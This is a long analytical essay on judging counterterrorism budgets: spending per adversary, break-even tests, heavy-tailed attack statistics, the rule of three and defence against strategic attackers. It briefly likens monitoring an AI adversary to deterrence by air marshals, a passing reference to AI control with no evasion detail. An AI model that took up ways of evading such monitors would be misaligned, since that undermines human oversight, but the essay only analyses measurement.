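Harm is proportional to the number of adversaries when they are alike and act alone, so a town with twice as many burglars can expect roughly twice as many burglaries. But one person with a nuclear device can do more damage than a thousand with knives, so a simple count is a poor measure of danger. Even within one group, a few members can account for most of the risk. If a plot by 100 people depends on the only member who can build the bomb, arresting that person removes nearly all the danger but lowers the count by one, while arresting 50 ordinary fighters halves the count and may hardly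 reduce the danger. Some members can also train others, an ability that ABC News's analysts emphasised, so two instructors can matter more than dozens of recruits.

### How spending changes the number of adversaries

Zakaria conceded on CNN that al-Qaeda was small partly because the United States had been chasing its members and bombing its leaders. This is a serious problem for the ratio, because a successful programme reduces the number of adversaries and so raises spending per adversary.

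Suppose a country would face 200 adversaries if it did nothing, and it spends $20 billion a year on a programme that deters or captures some of them. If 100 remain, it spends $200 million per adversary. If only ten remain, it spends $2 billion per adversary, so the better result looks ten times as wasteful. If the programme instead makes so many enemies that the number rises to 400, spending falls to $50 million per adversary, which looks like the best value of the three.

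Programmes that create enemies are a concern. Rumsfeld (2003), then US secretary of defence, asked senior officials in the memo *Global War on Terrorism* whether the United States was capturing, killing or deterring more terrorists each day than radical clerics were recruiting. He complained that his department had no way of knowing. He also noted that America was spending billions while the terrorists spent millions.

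In his question, recruitment is something the other side does. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the forces in Afghanistan, suggested in 2009 that military operations could also cause it. If there are ten insurgents in an area and soldiers kill two, he said, subtraction leaves eight. There might be only two left, if six of those eight decide that fighting has become too dangerous. More probably there would be as many as 20, because the dead men's brothers, sons and friends would join the fight.

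In *Counterinsurgency Math Revisited*, Thrall and Goepner (2018) believe that this happened globally. They estimate that there were 32,200 Islamist-inspired terrorists when the war on terror began and 109,000 by 2018, even though the United States had killed 60,000 since 2015. They also cite a survey of 11 countries. In all but Egypt, more people agreed than disagreed that American interference in the region justified armed operations against the United States.

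These figures show that killing large numbers of fighters did not shrink the movement, but they are weaker evidence that the killing made it grow. The civil war in Syria drew in many recruits for other reasons, and people who tell a pollster that violence is justified rarely become violent themselves. Measuring the effect of the spending requires an estimate of how many adversaries there would have been without it, which neither a headcount nor a change in the headcount provides.

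A similar dispute arose over the air marshals who guard American flights. In a statement reproduced by View from the Wing, Representative Jimmy Duncan of Tennessee complained that the service had averaged 4.2 arrests a year since 2001, at about $200 million each. Jon Adler, the president of an association of federal officers, replied in Police Magazine that the low number was "actually to their credit", because marshals deter crime on aircraft.

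Adler is right that a perfect deterrent would lead to no arrests, so cost per arrest cannot show that the air marshals are a waste of money. But a programme that guards against a nonexistent threat would also lead to no arrests. The same ambiguity affects the cost per dangerous action caught by a system that monitors an AI adversary. A White House assessment reported that the marshals met 96.2% of their target for covering high-risk flights in 2007, but it assumed that covering these flights reduces the chance of an attack, which Duncan doubted. Stewart and Mueller's case against the marshals is stronger than Duncan's because it does not rely on arrests.

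### Fixed costs and costs per head

Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million a year on a fence, cameras and guards. If 100 people want to break in, it spends $100,000 per potential intruder. If only one does, it spends $10 million on that person for the same protection, because the fence has to surround the building in either case.

The fence can be a good investment despite the higher ratio. If the one intruder has a 5% chance each year of getting in and causing $1 billion of damage, and the fence halves that chance, then the fence averts $25 million of expected loss a year for $10 million.

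Most real defences combine fixed costs with costs that depend on the number of adversaries:

total cost = fixed cost + (cost per head × number of adversaries)

Dividing by the number of adversaries gives:

cost per adversary = (fixed cost ÷ number of adversaries) + cost per head

As the number of adversaries falls, the first term grows without limit. A country with a few dangerous enemies will therefore have a high ratio whenever it uses defences with large fixed costs, even if it wastes nothing. Airport screening works this way. Staff have to check every passenger to find one hijacker, so the cost depends on the number of passengers.

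The war in Afghanistan had a similar cost structure. Biddle explains that American military doctrine called for about one soldier or police officer for every 50 civilians to be protected. For Afghanistan's 32 million people, that meant 640,000. Biddle calls this a crude yardstick, since some regions were much safer than others, and he hoped that most of the force would be Afghan. The rule does not depend on the number of insurgents, let alone the number of al-Qaeda members. The rationale is that a small group of motivated fighters can make a large area unsafe.

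Surveillance is the clearest exception, because each suspect watched around the clock needs a separate team of officers. At Stewart and Mueller's A$8 million per suspect, watching ten suspects costs A$80 million a year and watching 1,000 costs A$8 billion. Here the cost per adversary hardly changes with the number of adversaries, so it helps estimate the cost of watching one more.

### What else the money buys

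Even Think Progress, which helped spread the ratio, acknowledged that the comparison was complicated because American troops were also fighting the Taliban. Biddle cites estimates of 20,000 to 40,000 Taliban fighters. If they are the adversary, $100 billion a year is $2.5 million to $5 million per fighter, a few hundred times less than the figure per al-Qaeda member.

Supporters of the war named many other aims. In The Washington Times, James Carafano of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, warned that withdrawal could lead to civil war in Afghanistan, conflict between India and Pakistan, and the crumbling of NATO. Douglas Feith, a former Pentagon official, feared that other countries would be less willing to cooperate with the United States.

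Neither a list of aims nor a count of adversaries shows whether a budget is justified. Carafano and Feith gave no probabilities and did not say how much the war would reduce each danger. But if the other aims have some value, the threat from al-Qaeda has to justify only part of the cost. For example, if stability in Pakistan were worth $70 billion a year, the reduction in terrorism would need to be worth only $30 billion a year to cover the rest of the war's $100 billion annual cost.

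The problem is worse for Giraldi's $5 billion. The Pentagon's budget, excluding the war in Afghanistan, grew from $277 billion in 2001 to $671 billion in 2012. That $394 billion increase makes up most of his total, and it paid for whatever the armed forces do, including deterring other states. He could hardly have found a precise figure for counterterrorism alone. A working group at the Stimson Center, a think tank, later estimated that the United States had spent at least $2.8 trillion on counterterrorism since September 11. One of its members reports in Just Security's *The Unknown Cost of America's Counterterrorism Efforts* that the exercise raised the question of what counts as counterterrorism.

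### Average cost and the next dollar

Spending per adversary is an average, so even a high ratio cannot show where spending should stop. A fence that goes three-quarters of the way round a site keeps out almost nobody, because intruders can walk through the gap, so the last stretch adds more security than all the rest. With other defences, the early purchases provide most of the protection. The National Academies warn that more spending on counterterrorism cannot be expected to raise security in proportion, partly because attacks are often cheap compared with the damage they do.

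The distinction matters for the Afghanistan ratios. The decision in December 2009 was whether to send 30,000 more troops, so the relevant cost was the extra $30 billion, or $300 million per fighter. ABC News had used that number but mislabelled it. The $1 billion figure is based on the cost of the whole war, and would be relevant to a decision to leave altogether. To judge the reinforcements, Obama also needed to know how much risk the 30,000 troops would remove beyond what the troops already there were removing.

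### A per-adversary test that works

A sound version of the ratio compares spending per adversary with the loss it averts per adversary. The steps that follow adapt Mueller and Stewart's break-even formula, which uses attacks instead of adversaries. This adaptation is not part of their analysis.

Suppose that without a programme there would be N adversaries. Each has a yearly chance p of carrying out a successful attack, and each attack would cause a loss L. The expected annual loss is then N × p × L. If the programme removes a share r of this loss, it averts N × p × L × r a year, so it is worth its yearly cost C when:

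C < N × p × L × r

Dividing both sides by N gives the test per adversary:

C ÷ N < p × L × r

Spending per adversary is justified when it is less than the yearly chance that one adversary attacks, multiplied by the loss from an attack and by the share of risk the spending removes.

In the running example, the programme costs $200 million a year for each of the 100 adversaries and averts an expected loss of 0.001 × $1 trillion × 0.5, or $500 million, for each. The programme is therefore good value, even though the spending per adversary sounds absurd.

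Suppose a country spends $5 billion a year on security and has 10,000 adversaries, each with a 1% chance per year of carrying out an attack that costs $10 million.

| | Few adversaries, catastrophic attacks | Many adversaries, small attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of adversaries | 100 | 10,000 |
| Yearly chance that each one attacks | 0.1% | 1% |
| Loss per attack | $1 trillion | $10 million |
| Expected annual loss | $100 billion | $1 billion |
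| Security spending | $20 billion | $5 billion |
| Spending per adversary | $200 million | $500,000 |
| Expected loss per adversary | $1 billion | $100,000 |

The second country spends 400 times less per adversary than the first, but it is wasting money, because its $5 billion programme would avert only $1 billion of losses even if it stopped every attack. Anyone who compared the two budgets only by spending per adversary would cut the first country's by mistake.

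If the spending changes the number of adversaries, N has to be the number there would be without the programme, and r has to include all of the programme's effects on the risk. If the programme scares off half of a group of identical adversaries and does nothing else, r is 50%. If it provokes enough recruitment to increase the risk, r is negative and the programme fails the test at any price.

For a decision about part of a budget, C should be the cost of that part and r the additional risk it removes. The second $10 billion in the running example fails this test because it costs $100 million per adversary but averts only $80 million.

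N appears on both sides of the test, so an analyst who can estimate the number of attacks directly does not need to count adversaries. Suppose the first country discovers that it has 200 adversaries instead of 100 but still expects one attack every ten years. Spending per adversary falls to $100 million and the averted loss per adversary to $250 million, so the programme is as worthwhile as before. The new count would matter only if it changed the expected number of attacks. Much of the argument over whether al-Qaeda had 50 or 1,000 members in Afghanistan was therefore irrelevant, unless the extra fighters made an attack on the West more likely.

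We can also roughly apply the test to the war itself, which cost $1 billion per al-Qaeda member. Generously assuming the war removed half of the risk, it would break even only if each member otherwise had a 1% chance per year of causing another attack on the scale of September 11, which cost about $200 billion. For 100 members, that means an average of one such attack every year. If the danger is a nuclear attack costing $5 trillion, the break-even chance falls to 0.04% per member, or 4% a year for the group.

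Few people in 2010 expected a September 11 every year. A 4% yearly chance of nuclear terrorism also looks high compared with Biddle's account, in which al-Qaeda would get a weapon only after the Taliban had retaken Kabul, Pakistan's government had fallen and the new rulers had lost or given away part of the arsenal. He accepted that the chance of the whole sequence was probably low. The calculation leaves out the war's other aims and any protection that would last after the troops went home. It also leaves out soldiers' deaths, which would count against the war. The critics may well have been right that the United States was spending too much, but the evidence for their view is the low expected rate of catastrophic attacks, not the number of fighters.

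### What the ratio is good for

The ratio is useful for prompting people to ask what a budget is meant to achieve. Obama had described his overarching goal as defeating al-Qaeda in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and Panetta said that "our whole mission there" was to deny al-Qaeda a safe haven. Zakaria compared the stated goal with the official headcount and reasonably asked whether there was a more cost-effective way to contain such a weak group. In Mother Jones' *Have We Won the War on Terror* (2010), the political scientist Dan Drezner likewise responds to Panetta's estimate by asking for "some rational cost-benefit analysis" of counterterrorism. He treats the small number as a reason to do the analysis, which is much safer than using it as a substitute.

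Such questions also make defenders state their real reasons. If the purpose of the war was to protect Pakistan's nuclear weapons, the public could ask how much a war in the neighbouring country would help, and whether the money would do more good elsewhere. *New Estimate of Strength of Al Qaeda*, a press report from the days after Panetta's interview, shows the debate without such reasons. It puts al-Qaeda's strength in the whole region at fewer than 500, then relays officials' warnings against comparing this number with the 100,000 troops, because al-Qaeda had allies and might regain its haven. Both points are reasonable, but neither helps decide whether 100,000 troops was too many or too few.

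The ratio can also help set a budget when costs rise with each adversary, as with surveillance. Even then, an agency should rank suspects by the danger each poses, since an average over all of them would justify watching either everyone or no one.

### Few but terrible adversaries do not justify any budget

Some supporters of large security budgets make the opposite mistake, arguing that because a handful of people could cause an immense disaster, no sum is too large to stop them. The journalist Ron Suskind called one version of this argument the "one percent doctrine". As Biddle summarises it, Vice President Dick Cheney held that policy should treat any risk of nuclear attack above 1% as a certainty. If an attack would cost $1 trillion and its probability is just over 1%, a government following this doctrine would put the expected loss at $1 trillion instead of about $10 billion, and could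 spend up to 100 times too much.

Biddle rejects the doctrine and says that the stakes in Afghanistan "do not merit infinite cost", but he also argues that a low probability can be worth paying to reduce. He notes that most Americans buy life insurance, although a person aged 45 to 54 has less than a 0.5% chance of dying in a given year. The comparison supports paying something, but people also consider the premium when they decide whether to buy life insurance.

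Arkedis comes closer to the mistake. He calls it tempting to rely on cheaper special forces raids and air strikes, but says that this "roll of the dice isn't worth it", because another September 11 would put thousands more lives and hundreds of billions of dollars at stake. He gives the loss per attack, but not the chance of an attack under the cheaper policy or the share of that chance the larger war would remove. Without those two numbers, nobody can tell whether the extra billions are worth paying.

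The per-adversary test limits such arguments. In the running example, perfect protection would be worth at most $100 billion a year, and the programme that halves the risk would be worth at most $50 billion. If the programme's price rose from $20 billion to $60 billion, the country would lose $10 billion a year by buying it, even though the number of enemies and the danger they pose had not changed.

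## What a low death toll does and does not show

Much of the case against large counterterrorism budgets rests on how few people terrorists kill outside war zones. Mueller and Stewart, in *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (2018), count about six deaths a year in the United States from Islamist terrorism since September 11, 2001, which puts each person's yearly risk at about one in 50 million. In 2011, 431 Americans drowned in bathtubs. The table gives some of their other figures.

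| Cause of death in the United States | Period | Deaths per year | Yearly risk per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 2014 | 33,736 | 1 in 9,500 |
| Drowning in a bathtub | 2011 | 431 | 1 in 725,000 |
| Accidents caused by deer | 2012 | 200 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Lightning | 2006–2015 | 31 | 1 in 9.8 million |
| Terrorism of all kinds | 2002–2016 | 8 | 1 in 39 million |
| Terrorism of all kinds | 1970–2016 | 74 | 1 in 4 million |

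Critics call the comparison "the bathtub fallacy". One critic, Kenneth Anderson, suggests in Lawfare that such comparisons began with an earlier book by Mueller. Mueller and Stewart answer five of the critics' arguments: that terrorists plot and may get better at killing, that the death toll is low because the defences work, that terrorism does wider harm by spreading fear, that bathtubs are useful, and that public fear forces governments into expensive overreactions.

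### Are deaths low because the defences work?

In 2009 former Vice President Dick Cheney claimed that the security measures adopted after September 11 had saved "perhaps hundreds of thousands of lives". To examine claims like this, Mueller and Stewart reviewed 124 Islamist plots against the United States up to the end of 2017. The plotters carried out 27 in some form and killed people in ten. The authorities broke up the other 97, but most of the people involved were amateurs with few weapons and poor plans. Mueller and Stewart think the toll might have risen from six deaths a year to 12 or even 18 if nobody had stopped them.

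Officials often reply that they have foiled other plots they cannot discuss. Marc Sageman, who followed the American plots as a member of the intelligence community, says he saw no significant plot that the government had disrupted and kept secret. The journalist Dana Priest asked officials for even general descriptions of such plots and received none.

Security measures may also deter people from plotting at all. Mueller and Stewart accept that these measures have made military bases and aircraft less attractive targets. But anyone determined to kill can still shoot people in a shopping mall or derail a train. If the West had many such people, attacks on easy targets would be common. Such attacks are rare, so they conclude that there are very few terrorists to stop.

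This argument is good for small attacks but weaker for catastrophic ones, which usually take money, training, time or rare materials. Border controls, intelligence work and guards at nuclear sites are meant to deny attackers these things. A would-be hijacker who cannot get a visa may never appear in a list of plots. The estimate of 12 to 18 deaths also assumes that none of the foiled plots would have become a catastrophe. One more attack on the scale of September 11 would have added about 185 deaths a year over the period. Mueller and Stewart dismiss the 2006 plot to blow up transatlantic airliners partly because the police had it fully under surveillance, but that surveillance was itself a counterterrorism measure.

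### Fear, usefulness and politics

Mueller and Stewart agree that a count of deaths is only "a first cut", and they also estimate the wider costs. A year of bathtub drownings costs about $3.7 billion, including $1 million per death for the family's grief. The London bombings of 2005 killed 52 people, about an eighth as many as drown in bathtubs in a year, but cost about $5 billion because tourists and shoppers stayed away.

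Their estimates of the cost of September 11 range from $110 billion to about $250 billion in 2017 dollars, depending on how much economic disruption one attributes to the attacks. Averaged over 1970 to 2016, that is $2.3 billion to $5.3 billion a year. Terrorism therefore looks far less dangerous than bathtubs when one counts only recent deaths, but about as costly when one includes its wider effects and its worst attack.

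Mueller and Stewart suspect that the higher estimates exaggerate the effects of fear. About a quarter of Americans tell pollsters that September 11 permanently changed the way they live. Air travel took more than three years to recover, but Americans made more leisure trips and bought more cinema tickets in 2002 than in 2000. In Orlando, where a gunman killed 49 people in June 2016, hotel occupancy early the next year was slightly higher than before the attack.

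Some argue that people accept the risk of bathtubs because they want baths, whereas nobody gains from terrorism. Mueller and Stewart reply that societies also do little about useless dangers, such as lightning, once they are rare enough. They put the threshold at a yearly risk of roughly one in a million, or 300 to 400 American deaths. But this describes how people behave, not whether they are right to. Ignoring lightning is also safer than ignoring terrorism, because no single storm will kill a million people.

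Jennie Easterly and Joshua Geltzer, two former officials in the Obama administration, argue that terrorism demands attention as long as public reactions to it can redirect foreign policy and destabilise regions. Voters may insist on some response to an attack, but rarely on a trillion-dollar programme. Mueller and Stewart point to attacks after which American leaders did very little. After a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Lebanon in 1983, President Ronald Reagan eventually withdrew the remaining troops and easily won re-election the next year. After a bomb destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, the main response was a police investigation.

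### Why the worst attack matters most

The remaining argument is that the past toll is a poor guide because terrorists want to do much worse. Mueller and Stewart reply that September 11 was an aberration. Hardly any other terrorist attack has done even a tenth as much damage, and terrorists still rely mostly on bombs and bullets. They add that an uneven record does not prevent analysis, since tornado deaths can also vary twentyfold from year to year.

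Terrorism deaths are far more uneven than that. Of the 3,463 people terrorists killed in the United States from 1970 to 2016, 2,982 (86%) died in 2001, about 280 times the average for the other years. The start date therefore largely determines the average, as the last two rows of the table show.

Scott Alexander's *Terrorists vs. Chairs* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) criticizes a newspaper article that argued falling furniture kills as many Americans as terrorists do, because the article began its count just after September 11. Alexander writes that the same method could show that Haitians need not worry about earthquakes, because almost none had died in one since January 13, 2010, the day after an earthquake killed about 100,000 of them.

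Alexander does not claim that an earlier start date would be fair either, and he accepts that people probably overestimate terrorism. Even a count that starts on September 10, 2001 gives only about 200 deaths a year, fewer than bathtubs cause. He worries more about an attack that has not happened yet. One nuclear attack per century that killed three million people would average 30,000 deaths a year. He has no evidence that such attacks will be that frequent, but the example shows how much an average can depend on events that the record does not yet include.

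A short record of such heavy-tailed losses usually misleads. Suppose terrorists kill ten people a year in small attacks, and each year there is also a 2% chance of an attack that kills 3,000. The true long-run average is 10 + (0.02 × 3,000), or 70 deaths a year. Someone who estimates it from a ten-year record will get one of these results:

| Large attacks in the decade | Chance | Average deaths per year in the record |
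|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 10 |
| One | 17% | 310 |
| Two or more | 2% | 610 or more |

More than four in five decades give an average that is only a seventh of the true average of 70. Most of the others give one that is more than four times too high, and none comes close to the true figure. The typical observer will believe the danger is small until the first large attack, and will then probably overestimate it.

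### How unusual was September 11?

Researchers can compensate for the short record of catastrophes by using the much longer record of smaller attacks. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, took a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007 and removed September 11. The largest remaining attack was a truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, that killed about 500 people. From the remaining data, they estimated the probability of at least one attack as deadly as the one in New York, which killed 2,749 people.

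Clauset and Woodard fitted curves only to the larger attacks, mostly those with at least ten deaths. A power law fitted well. In it, the chance that an attack kills at least x people is proportional to x^−1.4, so attacks ten times as deadly are about 25 times as rare. Extending the curve implies that about one attack in 37,000 kills at least 2,749 people, so 13,274 attacks have about a 30% chance of including one. To account for chance variation in the data, they drew 10,000 random resamples of the record, refitted the curve to each, and averaged the results. They also tried two other curves that fitted about as well but fall faster at extreme sizes.

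| Curve | Chance of a September 11-sized attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, from ten deaths upwards | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point estimated from the data | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

"Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events" concludes that the size of September 11 was not a statistical fluke. It estimates the chance of at least one attack that large over 40 years at 11% to 35%, which corresponds to one somewhere in the world every 90 to 340 years. For 2012 to 2021, it forecasts a chance of 19% to 46% if terrorists kept up about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, and 4% to 12% if the number fell to 400.

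The journal printed six comments with the study, several of which challenge the use of small attacks to predict large ones. Reich and Porter (2013) fitted a more flexible curve and got a probability of about 9% using every attack with more than ten deaths, 1% using those with more than 50, and almost zero using those with more than 100. They compare the problem to predicting extreme rainfall in the southern United States, which comes mostly from tropical storms, so data on ordinary thunderstorms are of doubtful use. For attacks with explosives, Clauset and Woodard's estimate is 37%, but Mohler (2013) got about 4% when he fitted the 43 deadliest separately.

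The stated intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on simulated data with a known answer. In two of their six set-ups, intervals that should have contained the true probability 90% of the time did so only 64% and 71% of the time.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in their *Rejoinder*, warn that flexible curves can fit noise when few attacks are left in the sample, and only 33 attacks in Reich and Porter's data killed more than 100 people. They also prefer the power law because it is the only one of the curves with a published explanation of how terrorism might produce it. They accept that their study is "certainly not the final word".

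On this evidence, the chance of an attack as large as September 11 could be anywhere from almost nothing to one in three over 40 years. Mueller and Stewart therefore cannot show that September 11 was an aberration just by pointing to its size. But a government cannot get a reliable probability from the fitted curves, especially for a country at peace, since most recorded terrorism happens in war zones. The data also don't settle the argument about defences because, as Clauset and Woodard note, the record contains only attacks that got past the prevention in place at the time.

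### What 25 quiet years can rule out

The United States has had no attack on the scale of September 11 in the 25 years since. A simple formula called the rule of three shows how much reassurance this offers. If an event has the same chance p of happening in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an event has not occurred in n trials, we can say with 95% confidence that its chance per trial is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The trials can be years, surgical operations or uses of an AI system.

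After 25 years without an attack, the upper limit on the yearly chance of one is 12%. If an attack would cost $1 trillion, the expected annual loss could still be as high as $120 billion. This upper limit is a poor best guess. The country has had one such attack in the roughly 57 years since 1970, which suggests a yearly chance of just under 2%.

| True yearly chance of an attack | Chance of 25 quiet years |
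|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 7% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 1% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% |

Years without an attack are good evidence against forecasts that put the annual risk high. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year, which Mueller and Stewart calculate as a 91% chance of at least one explosion over the eleven years to 2018. They rightly count the absence of any explosion as evidence against his forecast. But at 1% a year, the chance of eleven years without an explosion would have been about 90%, so the same record barely counts against that lower forecast.

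Twenty-five years without such an attack also cannot show whether the yearly chance is 1% or 0.01%. For an attack that would cause $1 trillion in losses, the expected loss is $10 billion a year at 1% and $100 million at 0.01%. It would take 300 years without an attack to lower the upper limit on the yearly chance to 1%, and 3,000 years to lower it to 0.1%.

The limit also applies only to the risk with the defences in place. If the defences halve the risk, the rate without them could be as high as 24% a year. If they remove 90% of it, the rate without them could be more than one attack a year. So a government cannot use the rule of three to determine whether it is safe to cut the budget.

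The rule also assumes that the chance stays the same from year to year. White (2013), in another of the six comments, shows how badly this assumption can fail when people cause the event. In 1864 no American president had been assassinated, so the record implied none over the next 40 years, but three were killed by 1901. A forecaster using those decades in 1902 would have expected about five more assassinations during the twentieth century, but there was only one.

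### When the expected loss has no limit

If the tail is heavy enough, even a perfect record of the past would not produce a usable average. Suppose there is a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion loss, a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion loss, a 0.01% chance of a $10 trillion loss, and so on. Each step adds $1 billion to the expected annual loss, so the total is infinite if the steps never end.

Clauset and Woodard's main power law avoids this problem, because attacks ten times as deadly are 25 times as rare, so each tenfold increase in deadliness adds less to expected deaths than the one before. For international attacks, which make up 12% of their data, the fitted curve implies that attacks ten times as deadly are only about 8.5 times as rare. If that curve held at every size, the expected number of deaths would be infinite.

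In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman showed in work on climate change that ignorance alone can make an expected loss unlimited. His "dismal theorem" combines two ideas. First, limited data leave an analyst unsure how widely outcomes vary, and allowing for that uncertainty raises the calculated probability of extreme outcomes, even if the true distribution is an ordinary bell curve. Second, economists commonly assume that an extra dollar becomes more valuable as people get poorer, without limit as consumption approaches zero. Near total ruin, the value of a dollar then rises faster than the probability falls, so the calculation implies that society should give up almost everything it has now to secure a little more consumption in the future.

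Weitzman did not recommend doing so. Capping the possible loss makes the total finite, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap, which analysts cannot determine from data.

William Nordhaus, another economist, objected that the theorem holds only in special cases, when the tail is heavy enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Robert Pindyck argued that it makes little sense to give an extra dollar unlimited value, and showed that with a limit on that value, a thin-tailed risk can sometimes justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one. The harm from terrorism is capped, since an attack cannot kill more than the whole population. An infinite expected loss also cannot be used to set a budget. A measure that halves the risk leaves the expected loss infinite, so the calculation cannot show what the measure is worth, and every other danger with an infinite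 expected loss would have an equal claim on the same money.

These objections refute the case for an infinite budget, but Weitzman's practical warning still holds. When losses are heavy-tailed, the estimate depends mostly on what the analyst assumes about the worst cases, so a report is of little use if it omits those cases or caps them without stating the limit.

### Probability neglect and the Black Swan

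Cass Sunstein calls the opposite error probability neglect. In a 2001 experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. Voters who think about terrorism this way will demand nearly as much protection from a remote danger as from a likely one.

Sunstein doubts that statistics will calm people. According to Mueller and Stewart, he thinks discussing a tiny risk can increase people's concern even when most of what they hear is reassuring, and that changing the subject and letting time pass may work better. Mueller and Stewart would rather try an honest conversation. They recall that in 2007 Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, compared the risk of dying from terrorism to that of dying from lightning and told people to "get a life", and he won re-election two years later.

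Probability neglect is a reason to distrust public alarm as a guide to the budget, but it doesn't show that the budget is too high. People also neglect probability when they round a 1% chance down to zero.

Mueller and Stewart (2016), in *The curse of the Black Swan*, extend the criticism to experts, specifically the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who argues that rare shocks, which he calls Black Swans, produce almost everything in social life. They object that he defines a Black Swan as an event with an extreme impact, so he never has to consider shocks that had little effect. For example, in 1985 a bomb destroyed an Air India flight from Canada and killed 329 people, 280 of them Canadians. Relative to population, Canada lost almost as many people as the United States did on September 11. Canada tightened airport security and opened a police investigation, and the attack had few lasting consequences.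 Mueller and Stewart conclude that a shock's impact depends mainly on how people react to it.

That is a fair point about September 11, since a government can choose whether to start a war. However, they also suggest that the 2011 Japanese tsunami may not count as a Black Swan, although it killed nearly 20,000 people, because the reaction to it was mild. They are measuring political aftermath, but a government setting a security budget also has to count the dead. A nuclear explosion in a city would do enormous direct damage however calmly the survivors behaved.

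The "curse" in their title is that an extreme reaction tends to become permanent. People keep treating an aberration as a sign of things to come, "despite repeated disconfirming evidence". When they wrote, the United States had gone 15 years without another attack like September 11. That was strong evidence against expecting such an attack every few years, but almost none against expecting one per century.

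## Attackers who choose: why defence differs from insurance

An insurer can price storm cover from the record of past storms because fitting shutters to a house does not change where a hurricane strikes. Attackers choose their targets, so guarding one building can lead them to attack another. A record of past attacks reflects the defences in place at the time, and an estimate based on it can become wrong as soon as the defender changes those defences.

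A strategic attacker observes the defences and then chooses where and how to strike. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) starts from the 9/11 Commission's finding that terrorists analyse defences and plan accordingly. The chance that such an attacker strikes a given target depends partly on what the defender does.

### Dividing protection between two targets

Suppose target A is worth 100 and target B is worth 40, and a defender has one unit of protection to divide between them. A fraction of a unit cuts the chance that an attack succeeds by that fraction, so a full unit makes a target safe. If A gets a share x, B gets 1 − x. The expected loss is 100 × (1 − x) if something strikes A and 40 × x if it strikes B.

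Consider a natural hazard that is equally likely to strike either target. The expected loss is:

0.5 × 100 × (1 − x) + 0.5 × 40 × x = 50 − 30x

The expected loss falls as x rises, so the defender should give all the protection to A, which brings the expected loss to 20. But a strategic attacker who sees this will attack B and cause a loss of 40, twice what an analyst would predict if they still assumed a 50% chance of an attack on B.

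Against a strategic attacker, the defender should make the more attractive target as unattractive as possible. Moving protection from A to B makes A more attractive and B less so, and the best division is the one that makes them equal:

100 × (1 − x) = 40 × x

100 = 140x

x ≈ 0.714

A therefore gets about 71% of the protection and B about 29%. The attacker can expect to destroy about 28.6 wherever he strikes.

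| Share of protection for A | Loss if A is struck | Loss if B is struck | Loss from a random hazard | Loss from a strategic attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 71% | 28.6 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| 50% | 50 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

In the first two rows, protecting only A costs 20 against chance and 40 against a strategic attacker, while the split costs 28.6 against either. For a defender who does not know which threat it faces, the split is better if the probability of a strategic attacker is above 3/7 (about 43%).

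The attacker's freedom to choose also changes what protection is worth. With no protection, he would attack A and destroy 100. An analyst who assumed he would always attack A would value full protection of A at 100, but it is worth only 60, because he can still destroy 40 at B. The best split between A and B is worth 71.4. If the chance of an attack is 1% a year, the best split is worth about 0.7 a year, and the defender should pay no more than that for it.

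Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solve a more general version of this problem for many sites. The defender should concentrate resources where they do the most good if the threat is random, but spread them to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites if the attacker is strategic. Golany and colleagues note that neither solution matches the common practice of dividing resources proportionally.

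In the two-target example, the best split is proportional to value only by coincidence. Suppose there is a third target, C, worth 20. Dividing the unit in proportion to value would give A 62.5%, B 25% and C 12.5%, and the attacker could expect to destroy 37.5 by striking A. The defender does better to leave C unprotected and keep the old split between A and B, because 20 is less than the 28.6 that the attacker can already expect from striking either of them. Protecting C is worthwhile only once the defender has more than 1.3 units, which is enough to push the expected loss at both A and B below 20.

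The political scientist Robert Powell also developed general models of this kind in 2007. In his basic model, as in the example, the defender does best by minimising the most the attacker can gain.

### Cox's objections to the product formula

The usual formula for risk multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argues that this can mislead anyone who uses it to allocate defences against terrorism. One reason is that the formula does not adjust for correlations among its factors. Suppose a depot is wide open half the time and impregnable the other half. An attacker has a 10% chance of attacking it in a given year, and he waits until it is open. Multiplying 10% by the average vulnerability of 50% gives a 5% chance of a successful attack, but the true chance is 10%.

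Cox also objects that risks calculated for separate targets do not add up to the total risk. If two bridges connect an island to the mainland, destroying one might only cause delays, but destroying both would cut the island off. An analyst who scores each bridge separately will miss most of the danger. He adds that the three numbers are ambiguous and subjective, and that risk scores cannot produce the best allocation of defences.

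He recommends two-level optimisation instead. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that gives the best result after that response. The two-target calculation is a very small example of this.

The National Academies committee rejected multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence to calculate terrorism risk, but accepted it for natural hazards, because weakening a building does not make a storm more likely to strike it. The committee advised DHS to describe terrorism risk only as a function of the three factors.

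### What the formula's defenders answer

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defend expected consequences as "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". They see no fundamental difference between probabilities for terrorists, floods and reactors, because every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows.

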